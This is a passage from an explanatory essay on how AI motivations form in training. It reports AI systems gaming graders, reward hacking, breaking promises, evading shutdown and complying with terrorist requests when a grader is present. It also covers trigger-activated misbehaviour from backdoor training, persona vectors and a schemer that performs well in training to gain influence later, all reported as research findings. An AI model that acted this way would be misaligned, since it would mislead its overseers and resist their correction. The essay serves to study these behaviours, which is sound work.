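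Grietzer and Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities within a maze change as it moves. Their data could not show this because they recorded only one choice per maze, and detecting a change requires at least two choices from different squares in the same maze.

The clearest sign of inconsistency would be the mouse turning back. Once it takes the branch that leads to the cheese, each step brings it closer to the cheese and further from the corner, so a mouse with the simple utility function should become more inclined to continue. If the network favours the cheese at the fork but favours going back three squares later, its priorities have changed. The network has no memory, so researchers can place the mouse on any square and read the probability of each move. The team plotted these probabilities as arrows on maps of many mazes, and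 Grietzer and Turner noted that the maps could be used to test for inconsistency.

### Changing the cheese channels

Halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels, which are grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked at the channels while moving the cheese around and identified 11 with high values at the cheese's position.

The channels could track the cheese without the rest of the network using them, so Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese positions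 differed and 11% when they matched.

Even if the theory were exactly right, the first figure would be below 100%, because the routes to two cheese positions can start with the same move and the mouse sometimes ignores cheese. The second figure should have been zero, so the channels must also carry other information that affects behaviour.

A second measurement gave a less clear result. The researchers averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the cheese channels with 11 others picked at random.

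| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese changed. But they also had a larger effect than the other channels when the position stayed the same, which the theory does not predict. Turner thought these results were somewhat weaker than they would be if the theory were exactly true. He suggested that the team may have picked channels that strongly affect behaviour in general, and that an average over all squares hides large changes at a few important squares.

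The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner and less well further away.

To measure how well the edits worked, the researchers removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly there. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If each move on a ten-move route had these probabilities, the mouse would go straight to the target about 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. It could still arrive after a few wrong moves, so its overall chance of getting there is higher.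 Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Grietzer suggested that each channel starts a slightly different computation that leads the mouse to cheese under slightly different conditions. On that view, the mouse has several subshards for cheese, and whether to count them as one unit or many is partly a matter of convention.

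### Belief or motivation

A reader of Turner and colleagues' post asked why they called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the mouse equally well. On that reading, editing the channel would change the situation that the cheese unit evaluates in the context-weighted model, but not the unit's utility function or weight.

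Turner answered that the motivation is all the computation that attracts the mouse to whatever place the channels indicate. By his definition, the record of the cheese's position is one component of the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that are not motivations. The reader agreed with that, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more intelligent agent, since its plans could depend on those beliefs in complicated ways.

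The test suggested for the baby's record of the juice's location would not work here, because the mouse only ever seeks the cheese. An agent that sought cheese when hungry and avoided it when full would be a better subject. If a single edit to its record of the cheese's position redirected both the seeking and the avoiding, the edited activations would hold a belief that the two motivations share.

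In another experiment, the researchers recorded all 32,768 activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese in most of 100 mazes. Random changes of a similar size made its movements incoherent.

Subtracting the vector may only hide the cheese from the network, rather than remove the desire for it. Adding the vector had no effect, as one would expect if the network had already detected the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. In many mazes, the mouse behaved exactly the same after the subtraction as it did with no cheese in the maze. A commenter pointed out that the same subtraction on the input picture would erase the cheese.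 In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects, so hiding the cheese is not a complete explanation.

The researchers made a similar vector for the corner. They edited a maze so that its highest reachable point on the right was further up, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. They guessed that the vector raises the priority of reaching the corner. Since the edit moved the highest reachable point, the vector might instead change where the network locates the corner.

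Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. This is some evidence that the two influences are separate, because edits to a single shared mechanism would be more likely to interfere with each other.

### Detecting cheese and acting on it

A later study of the same network tested how far the cheese's influence extends, using 15-by-15 mazes with no inner walls. Cheese strongly changed the mouse's moves when nearby and hardly at all when far away. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top-right corner mainly when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the maze, its preferred direction looked almost arbitrary.

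The author expected the later layers of the network to lose information about cheese that was too far away to affect behaviour. To check, they trained probes on each layer's activations to detect whether the maze contained cheese. The probes were nearly perfect in most layers, wherever the mouse was, and still about 90% accurate at the output layer, which determines the move. In the layer with the 11 cheese channels, a single activation was enough to detect whether cheese was present.

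This rules out one simple account of how context activates a unit, that the unit stays dormant until the network detects the trigger. The network detects distant cheese, but its moves barely depend on it, so the cheese's influence must become local after detection. The author compared activations with and without cheese and found where this may happen. In the early layers, the difference was about the same at any distance. In the later layers, it was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded at about four squares away diagonally.

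These are correlations, and the author did not change the later activations to see whether the mouse would respond to distant cheese. Mazes without walls are also very different from the ones in training, so the strange behaviour in the middle of an empty maze may reveal little about the mouse's attraction to the corner in ordinary mazes.

### A checklist for a unit

The maze experiments suggest four requirements for a claim that a network contains a particular motivational unit.

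1. **Trigger.** A condition that researchers specify in advance predicts when the unit affects behaviour, including in situations they did not use to find it.
2. **Internal carrier.** Some identifiable activations or weights vary with the thing the unit is about. A successful probe is evidence for a carrier, but it does not show that the network uses it.
3. **Causal effect.** Changing the carrier changes behaviour in the predicted direction, and does so more than changes of the same size elsewhere in the network.
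4. **Separability.** Researchers can weaken the unit without damaging the agent's abilities, its other motivations or its beliefs about the world.

The evidence is much better for cheese than for the corner.

| | Cheese | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Largely shown: few steps to the cheese, and cheese near the corner | Not shown: the choices reveal its strength only relative to cheese |
| Internal carrier | Shown: 11 channels, plus others not yet found | Not shown: a difference between two mazes, with no particular channels identified |
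| Causal effect | Shown: swaps and edits redirect the mouse, though only partly | Partly shown: adding the vector works and subtracting it does not |
| Separability | Partly shown: the mouse still finds its way to the top right, but may simply not see the cheese | Not shown: nobody has removed the attraction to the corner and left the rest intact |

The failure to remove the corner unit matters because the mouse might not have one. It could instead have a general tendency to go up and right, which would take it to the corner in most mazes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by building special levels, as with the walk-through wall in CoinRun. These would be mazes where the path to the top-right corner first leads a long way down or left. If the mouse takes that path from squares where it has an easier way up, a directional habit is a poor explanation.

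The fourth requirement is the hardest for any agent to meet. Two units that share a circuit would fail it, even if each had its own trigger. A researcher could relax the requirement by asking only that some edit affect one unit much more than the other.

### Would a stronger network have one goal?

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post argued that the mouse was too weak to provide much evidence about more capable agents. The commenter thought a better network might learn an explicit route-finding method, and expected that as performance improved, "it plans a way to the cheese" would become a simpler and more accurate description than shard theory. They offered even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in the same test. Turner said a result above 90% would somewhat surprise him.

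Turner replied that the network performed its task well. It reached the cheese in almost every training maze, as did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. He thought that a search would be very awkward to represent in networks of this type. He also said that a shard-based agent can consider the consequences of its actions, as long as it does not search for the best way to achieve one fixed objective.

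The commenter also argued that the corner-seeking came from the narrow training. They predicted that version 15, which was trained with cheese placed across a much larger area, would reach it more than 95% of the time. Turner checked the original results and congratulated them on the prediction. He added that a 15-by-15 block covers many mazes entirely, and that he could still find a few videos where version 15 did not go to the cheese. Broader training therefore removes most of the behaviour that the statistics describe. An attraction to the corner might remain in version 15 but rarely affect its choices, and the same interventions could be used to look for it.

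The objection claims both that a stronger network would plan and that it would have a single goal. Later studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, support the first claim. The player has to think ahead because a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play without being given a model of the game. Its network is convolutional like the mouse's, but unlike the mouse's it has a memory and repeats its computation three times before each move.

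They say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They began by training probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes that had only the picture of the board. Together, the outputs of the activation probes map the route the agent is going to take.

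These maps change as the network computes. In some levels, the first map shows a short route that turns out to be blocked, and a later map shows a longer route that works. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the maps became better predictions of its later actions. The network seemed to extend its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The evidence that the network evaluates plans consists mostly of examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network forms them.

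To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the activations using the directions the probes had learned, so that the network would represent the long route as its plan. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in at most 34%.

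*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reached similar conclusions about the same type of agent. It also reports a failed search for activations that represent the value of each plan, a natural thing to look for because a planner with one utility function needs some way to rank plans. The failure does not show that such a value is absent, since the network may rank plans by a rule that the probe could not detect. Only some of these findings held in a network without the repeated computation, which gives some support to Turner's view that planning depends on the type of network. However, Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in such a network, and they cite other work that found signs of looking ahead in a chess-playing agent.

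So reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone designing one. These studies do not test the second claim, that a planner will have a single goal, because the boxes and targets required the same behaviour in training and in the tests. A Sokoban agent could also have several motivations sharing one planner, as in Chan's account of shards that bid for plans.

Researchers could test this by adapting the maze experiment. They could train a Sokoban agent on levels where the targets are always in the top-right corner, then move the targets elsewhere. Before the agent moved, the probes would show where it planned to push each box. If it planned to push boxes to the targets in some levels and to the empty corner in others, it would be a planner with more than one goal.

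## Which motivations training strengthens in language models

In the maze experiments, researchers look for units in a finished network. They can also start with training and define a unit as whatever training makes stronger or weaker. Language models suit this approach because developers save copies, called checkpoints, at different stages of training, and researchers can compare them. The definition depends on what "stronger" means.

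### A logit for each shard

Chan's toy model gives each shard i a number zᵢ, called its logit. The agent follows that shard's advice with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Two shards with equal logits each control the agent 50% of the time. If one shard's logit is 3 higher, that shard controls the agent 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95% of the time. Chan used the model to illustrate how a strategic shard could take over. A health shard that steers someone away from the sweet shop also keeps the sweet shard from being reinforced, so the health shard's logit keeps rising while the sweet shard's stays the same.

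Chan didn't specify how much a reward raises a logit, but REINFORCE supplies a formula. Averaged over many episodes, its update is

Δzᵢ = α · pᵢ · (Rᵢ − R̄)

Rᵢ is the average return when the agent follows shard i, and R̄ is the agent's overall average return. A shard strengthens only if Rᵢ is greater than R̄, and it strengthens faster if the agent already follows it often.

Suppose a coding model has two units. One tries to solve each problem as the user stated it, and passes the automatic tests 80% of the time. The other works out what the grader checks, and passes 90% of the time. With α = 1, the time the grader-directed unit needs to reach 95% control depends heavily on where it starts:

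| Starting share of control | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 120 |
| 1% | about 670 |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 |

These are averages, and a real training run might never sample a unit that acts once in 10,000 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this dependence using three versions of a model that differ in how likely they are to produce a target behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The target is a particular string of text in one task and the solution to a competition problem about pairs of integers in the other. The research group Geodesic describes the same tendency as "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, and argues for paying more attention to what a model is like just before heavy reinforcement learning. Turner's later view of reward-seeking fits this arithmetic,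 since reward-directed reasoning starts with a higher share in a model that has read about reward.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published a more general account, the behavioral selection model, in December 2025. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, which they define as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A cognitive pattern is similar to a shard in that a context can activate it, but the definition doesn't require past reinforcement, so a heating controller whose weights an engineer set by hand would still contain a cognitive pattern.

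A pattern's *influence* is the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for what the AI does, or roughly how much the action probabilities would change without it. Influence differs from control in Chan's model. Suppose one shard is in control 95% of the time and another 5%, and both recommend running the tests before submitting some code. Removing either shard alone would change nothing, so neither has influence here, even the one that is usually in control. But if both were removed, the model might never run the tests, so a researcher who removed patterns one at a time would miss their combined influence.

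Some patterns that influence an AI's actions are not motivations. For example, Turner's rubbish-collecting AI might contain the rule "if rubbish is near the centre of view, run the grabbing routine", which includes no belief about what grabbing will achieve. A motivation depends on such beliefs, so an AI acting on one should switch to a different action once they change.

Selection connects the patterns to training. A pattern affects what the AI does, the AI's behaviour affects its reward, and the resulting update changes the pattern's influence. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect AIs to have patterns whose behaviour causes those same patterns to be selected. For a coding agent, the chain of causes might run from code that passes the tests, to a high score, to an update that strengthens whatever produced the code, to influence over what the AI does after release. Several quite different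 sets of motivations would do well:

- A reward-seeker aims for the high score.
- A schemer has some long-term goal, almost any goal, and performs well in training because selection will give it influence later.
- A collection of context-dependent patterns, as in shard theory, fixes bugs in one situation and writes tests in another without referring to the score at all.

If all three write the same code, the reward cannot favour one over another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests some reasons training might still do so. A fitness-seeker is an AI that aims at being selected or at something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have one goal that applies in every context, so training may reinforce it in more situations than it reinforces a local habit. But a schemer also needs some computation that makes it stop seeking fitness when that no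 longer serves its long-term goal. If training never uses that computation, it may degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is a plausible guess about neural networks and does not follow from the model.

Under the selection principle, a pattern that regularly lowers the score should lose influence, provided that training samples it often enough and other patterns do better. But the principle can't identify an agent's motivation from good performance alone, as the CoinRun agents showed. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the model also omits reflection, although an AI might change its motivations by thinking about them. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that if an AI keeps learning after release, selection has no single endpoint, so anyone predicting its motivations has to specify a time.

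### Traits that spread without earning the reward

Researchers can measure what training strengthens without first deciding what the units are. They can pick a *trait*, anything they can score in a model's answers, such as whether an answer mentions the grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how traits change during reinforcement learning and arrives at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution.

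In the simplest case, let z be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The trait's rate z̄ changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have higher multipliers. Here is one step for a coding model whose grader rewards passing tests and ignores everything else:

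| Type of answer | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, mentions the grader | 15% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Passes, doesn't mention it | 35% | 1.2 | 42% |
| Fails, mentions the grader | 5% | 0.8 | 4% |
| Fails, doesn't mention it | 45% | 0.8 | 36% |

Mentions of the grader rise from 20% to 22%, even though they earn no reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured trait rates.

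In the table, hitchhiking can raise the share of answers that mention the grader to at most 30%, the share among answers that pass. Training would reach this limit if it continued until every answer passed. A real network could exceed 30%, because an update to one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

The covariance between mentioning the grader and passing doesn't show whether the mentions helped the model pass. Thinking about the grader may have produced better code, or a habit of reasoning at length may have produced both the mentions and the better code. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this distinction with a toy that sorts balls by size. If all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. To test this in a language model, one could remove the mentions, leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and see whether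 the pass rate falls.

Some of the traits that training strengthens bear little resemblance to motivations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a single sparse autoencoder to track a model's internal features through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The changes were concentrated in the late layers. Training mainly made the model produce a small set of formatting tokens more often, such as breaks between steps and markers around the answer. A definition of motivations as whatever training strengthens would therefore include formatting habits such as starting a new line.

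### Why variety may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Expressing these pressures as quantities lets researchers compare and test arguments that had mostly been verbal. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

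Using Chan's logits, suppose a model receives 600 updates, spread evenly over some number of environments. Each update adds 0.03 to the logit of a local routine that works only in the update's environment, and 0.01 to the logit of a general strategy that works in all of them. The general strategy's logit starts 4 below each local routine's.

| Environments | Gain of each local routine | Gain of the general strategy | General strategy's control |
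|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | almost 0% |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 27% |
| 12 | 1.5 | 6 | 62% |
| 60 | 0.3 | 6 | 85% |

The general strategy learns at a third of the speed but benefits from every update, so it catches up at nine environments. If it had started 5 behind instead of 4, it would have needed 18 environments.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can similarly start out less probable and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. According to the summary of the framework in *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), reward reinforces the motivation behind a behaviour and also improves the model's skill at carrying it out, and both effects spread to similar tasks. A behaviour may therefore become more successful during training because the model's skill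 has improved, with no change in its motivation.

A reader of *Physics of RL* concluded that reward-seeking can't be defined as whatever works across environments, because arithmetic also works across them. So do breaks between steps. The prediction about variety is about general strategies, and finding out whether the strategy that spread was reward-seeking requires a different kind of experiment.

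### Motivation, persona or learned response

When a model misbehaves after training, the training could have strengthened any of at least three things. The model might have acquired a motivation in Mallen and Shlegeris's sense, meaning that it favours actions it believes will lead to some result. It might have adopted a *persona*, a character whose traits tend to occur together in the text the model has read. Or it might have learned to respond to a cue regardless of the consequences.

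| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | New beliefs about which actions bring about the result | Other ways of bringing it about |
| Persona | Hints about what sort of character is speaking | Typical traits of that character, including useless ones |
| Learned response | Removing the cue | Little, except in similar situations |

The explanations can overlap. A model may have learned to adopt a persona in response to a cue, and that persona may come with motivations, as a villain in a story usually does.

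Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related distinction, drawn by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, between reflexes and goal-seeking. A language model that has picked up a clickbait style as a reflex will keep promising that the third reason is the one that matters, however often the user complains. OpenAI's agents were goal-seeking when they hacked the company Hugging Face, because the hack helped them with the benchmark they were working on. Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use but that harmful goal-seeking mostly doesn't, since such hacking would serve no purpose there. He based this on his own everyday work with two recent models, so it is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

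### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model motivated to win its grader's approval and a model motivated to do what its developers want will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader in some way and its beliefs about what earns a good score guide its actions, which excludes models that earn high reward out of habit.

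The experiment started with two copies of the same model, each trained on a different set of synthetic documents. In one example, the documents for the first copy imply that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in Python, while users prefer for-loops. The documents for the second copy imply the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the difference between their code shows whether the grader's preference or the users' preference has more effect.

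Højmark and colleagues did not put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one transcript they selected, a model reasons that it should side with the users because graders will reward that. Such a model looks loyal to users even though it sides with them for the reward.

The main subjects were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the difference stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is an important control because, if the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing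 documents, they should have become more responsive to every authority.

In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
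|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On Chan's logit scale, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Because the leadership's preference reverses along with the grader's, the difference measures how much more the grader's preference influences the model than the leadership's does. It would also grow if the leadership's preference had come to influence the model less, so the figures don't establish that a grader-seeking unit became more than five times as strong. Documents that changed only the grader's preference would help to separate the two explanations. The same ambiguity affects the mouse's choices between cheese and the corner.

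The method also distinguished an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b from one deliberately trained to reward-hack, meaning to get high scores by cheating on the tests. The ordinary version shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version shifted by 86.

This is good evidence for a motivation, at least in the behavioural sense, because a learned habit of breaking promises would not depend on what the documents said about the grader. A persona is harder to exclude, because the model could have learned to play an exam candidate who gives examiners what they want. That persona would include a motivation to please the grader, so the disagreement would be about where the motivation comes from. The experiment shows that the motivation exists but does not locate a carrier for it inside the network, so it meets only part of the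 checklist for a unit.

It also leaves the model's ultimate aim open. Højmark and colleagues count an AI as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. A further set of documents might distinguish these cases by teaching the model that graders still score its work but nobody uses the scores. A model that valued approval itself would keep following the grader, while one that used approval as a means would have no reason to.

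Reward-seeking need not be a model's only motivation. Højmark and colleagues measure it on a specified range of inputs because a model may rely on simple habits in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A shard theorist could describe reward-seeking in such a model as one shard among several.

The checkpoints were not the released version of o3. The newest models cheat less than many of their rivals. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Low rates are weak evidence about motivation, because a reward-seeker that expected its grader to penalise cheating would also avoid cheating.

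### Broad misbehaviour and its triggers

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that it began to misbehave more broadly, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model suggested that a bored user take expired medications and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

Both answers fit a certain kind of character, but neither helps anyone write insecure code, and it is hard to think of a plan that would call for both. A follow-up experiment makes the persona explanation more convincing because its training involved no wrongdoing. Some of the same researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then expressed 19th-century opinions on other subjects, including that a woman's proper place is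 in the home.

The reason for the insecure code also matters. When the user asked for it for a cybersecurity class, the model could provide it without becoming misaligned more generally, because writing it no longer suggested a malicious author. If the misalignment depended only on the code, it should have developed in both cases.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models misbehaved broadly, but only when the trigger was present, which is a clear case of contextual activation. A researcher who tested them only without the trigger would have judged them safe. The experiment shows that training can tie a range of behaviours to a single cue. It does not show that the cue activates a desire to do harm, since a cue that activated a villainous persona would have the same effect.

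The contrastive method could be adapted to test whether a triggered model aims to harm the user or has only picked up a villain's manner of speaking. Suppose two copies of the model read documents about two fictional household chemicals. One copy reads that the first chemical is dangerous and the second is harmless, and the other copy reads the reverse. Both are then asked to recommend a cleaning product. If the model aims to harm the user, each copy would recommend the chemical it believes is dangerous. If the model has only picked up the manner of speaking, it might sound sinister but recommend either one.

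The researchers in Betley's experiment chose the trigger, but Anthropic later found one that training had produced as a by-product. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on benchmarks. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it agreed to such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible in its environment.

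The prospect of a grade, rather than any particular type of task, seems to trigger this behavior. Reward-seeking would explain it if the model assumed that the grader wanted compliance. A learned tendency to complete any task by any means when there are signs of grading would also explain it. Qi and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations by telling the model that the grader gives full marks for refusing. A reward-seeking model should then refuse, while a model that had learned to complete every graded task should still comply.

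### Personas inside the network

The behaviour of models trained on insecure code suggests that the training activates a persona, and other researchers have looked for such a persona inside the network. In 2025 a team in Anthropic's fellows programme calculated *persona vectors* for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They averaged a model's activations over answers that displayed the trait and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the model display more of the trait. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active in emergently misaligned models. Strengthening a feature they associated with a toxic persona made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in a misaligned model.

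These results identify an internal carrier and show that it has a causal effect. The contrastive-belief experiment does neither. They also explain how training on code could change answers about history, if both depend on a shared direction in the network. It is less certain what the direction represents, because changing an activation may alter the model's picture of its situation instead of its motivation, as with the cheese vector. For example, an "evil" vector could make the model treat the conversation as fiction with a villain, which would change its answers in much the same way.

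A researcher could combine the two kinds of experiment by adding the vector to two copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the household chemicals. If the vector made each copy recommend the chemical it believed was dangerous, it would be changing more than the model's tone. If the vector also made the copies say they were writing a story, the change in motivation might depend on a change in belief.

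### The same behaviour with different reasons

What training strengthens also depends on how the model already understands the behaviour. Chloe Li's team in Anthropic's fellows programme trained two copies of a model on the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Before this training, one copy had read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the first copy then took pro-American positions on policy questions, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

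A definition based only on the rewarded behaviour would assign both copies the same unit, "prefers cream cheese". Their answers in other areas suggest that they learned different things, but these could equally be personas or motivations. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines a model's motivations less fully than its actions, and describes this as both an opportunity and a risk. If a model already has a good reason for what it does, training might reinforce that reason even in a flawed environment. Li's team did not test their method against reinforcement learning, where the pressure towards other motivations could be stronger.

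OpenAI researchers tried to strengthen good behaviour by adding a small share of conversations to reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking and deception in other areas, and the model became harder to steer towards harm. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens basic patterns of behaviour that work across domains.

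Those patterns might come from a concern for honesty, an honest persona, or a better idea of what graders like. Any of the three would raise benchmark scores, and a stable persona could explain the resistance to harmful prompts as well as a motivation could. Højmark and colleagues' method is a more direct test. OpenAI could teach two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether its graders reward honesty, then check whether the copy taught that honesty goes unrewarded still tells the truth.

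## What definitions changed in the dispute over power-seeking

Krakovna asked Turner what type of object a shard is during an argument about a theorem. She and Janos Kramar, a colleague at DeepMind, had tried to prove that trained agents will probably avoid being shut down. Turner had helped prove the earlier theorems they built on, and had since come to regret that work. Krakovna and Turner's 2023 exchange is a useful test of whether formal definitions help, because she insisted on them and he defended doing without them for now.

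### The argument for shutdown avoidance

In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open and therefore to avoid shutdown. But "most" referred to all possible reward functions, and training does not give agents goals at random from that whole collection. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, counted only the goals that fit what the agent did in training. Their argument has five steps:

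1. The agent learns a goal during training. They represent it as a reward function, which need not be the one that the developers used.
2. The goal comes at random from the *training-compatible goal set*. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action it takes there is the best one according to that function.
3. Rearranging the rewards that a goal gives to unvisited states produces another goal in the set.
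4. In a new situation, the agent acts optimally for its goal.
5. Under most of these rearrangements, staying on earns more than shutting down, so the agent will probably stay on.

In CoinRun, for example, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are in the set, because the coin was always at the end in training.

The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the discount factor γ is high. It further assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training, and that shutting down leads to a final state whose reward the agent collects only once.

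### The permutation step in a small case

Suppose a mouse learned in training to walk from a start square to some cheese, which ended the episode. It now stands at a new junction. One action shuts it down, and three others lead to squares X, Y and Z, where it can stay forever. With γ = 0.9, staying on a square forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the reward for a single visit.

One training-compatible goal gives the cheese 50, the start square 0, shutdown 20, X 1, Y 0.5 and Z 0. A mouse with this goal shuts down, because shutting down is worth 20 and the best square is worth only 10. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the squares reverses the choice:

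| Goal | Value of shutting down | Value of the best square |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 |
| Swap shutdown and X | 1 | 200 |
| Swap shutdown and Y | 0.5 | 200 |
| Swap shutdown and Z | 0 | 200 |

Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on, and no two shutdown goals share a counterpart. In general, if n squares can take part in such swaps, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on, or three quarters here. The true share can be much higher. If the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only once in 4,000 draws.

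A higher discount factor makes more squares count. Suppose the mouse needs 30 steps to reach a more distant square. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever is worth 0.47 times the reward for one immediate visit, so the square doesn't count. With γ = 0.99, staying there is worth about 75 times that reward.

The third step of the argument needs more support than Krakovna and Kramar gave it. They argued that the rewards for unvisited states do not affect the rewards the agent received in training. That is true, but a goal belongs to the set only if each training action was the best of all the available actions, including those the agent never took. Suppose the start square had a door to X that the mouse never used. Under the original goal, X is worth 10 and the cheese 50, so walking to the cheese was the best action. After the swap, X is worth 200, so the mouse should have used the door, and the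 new goal is not in the set.

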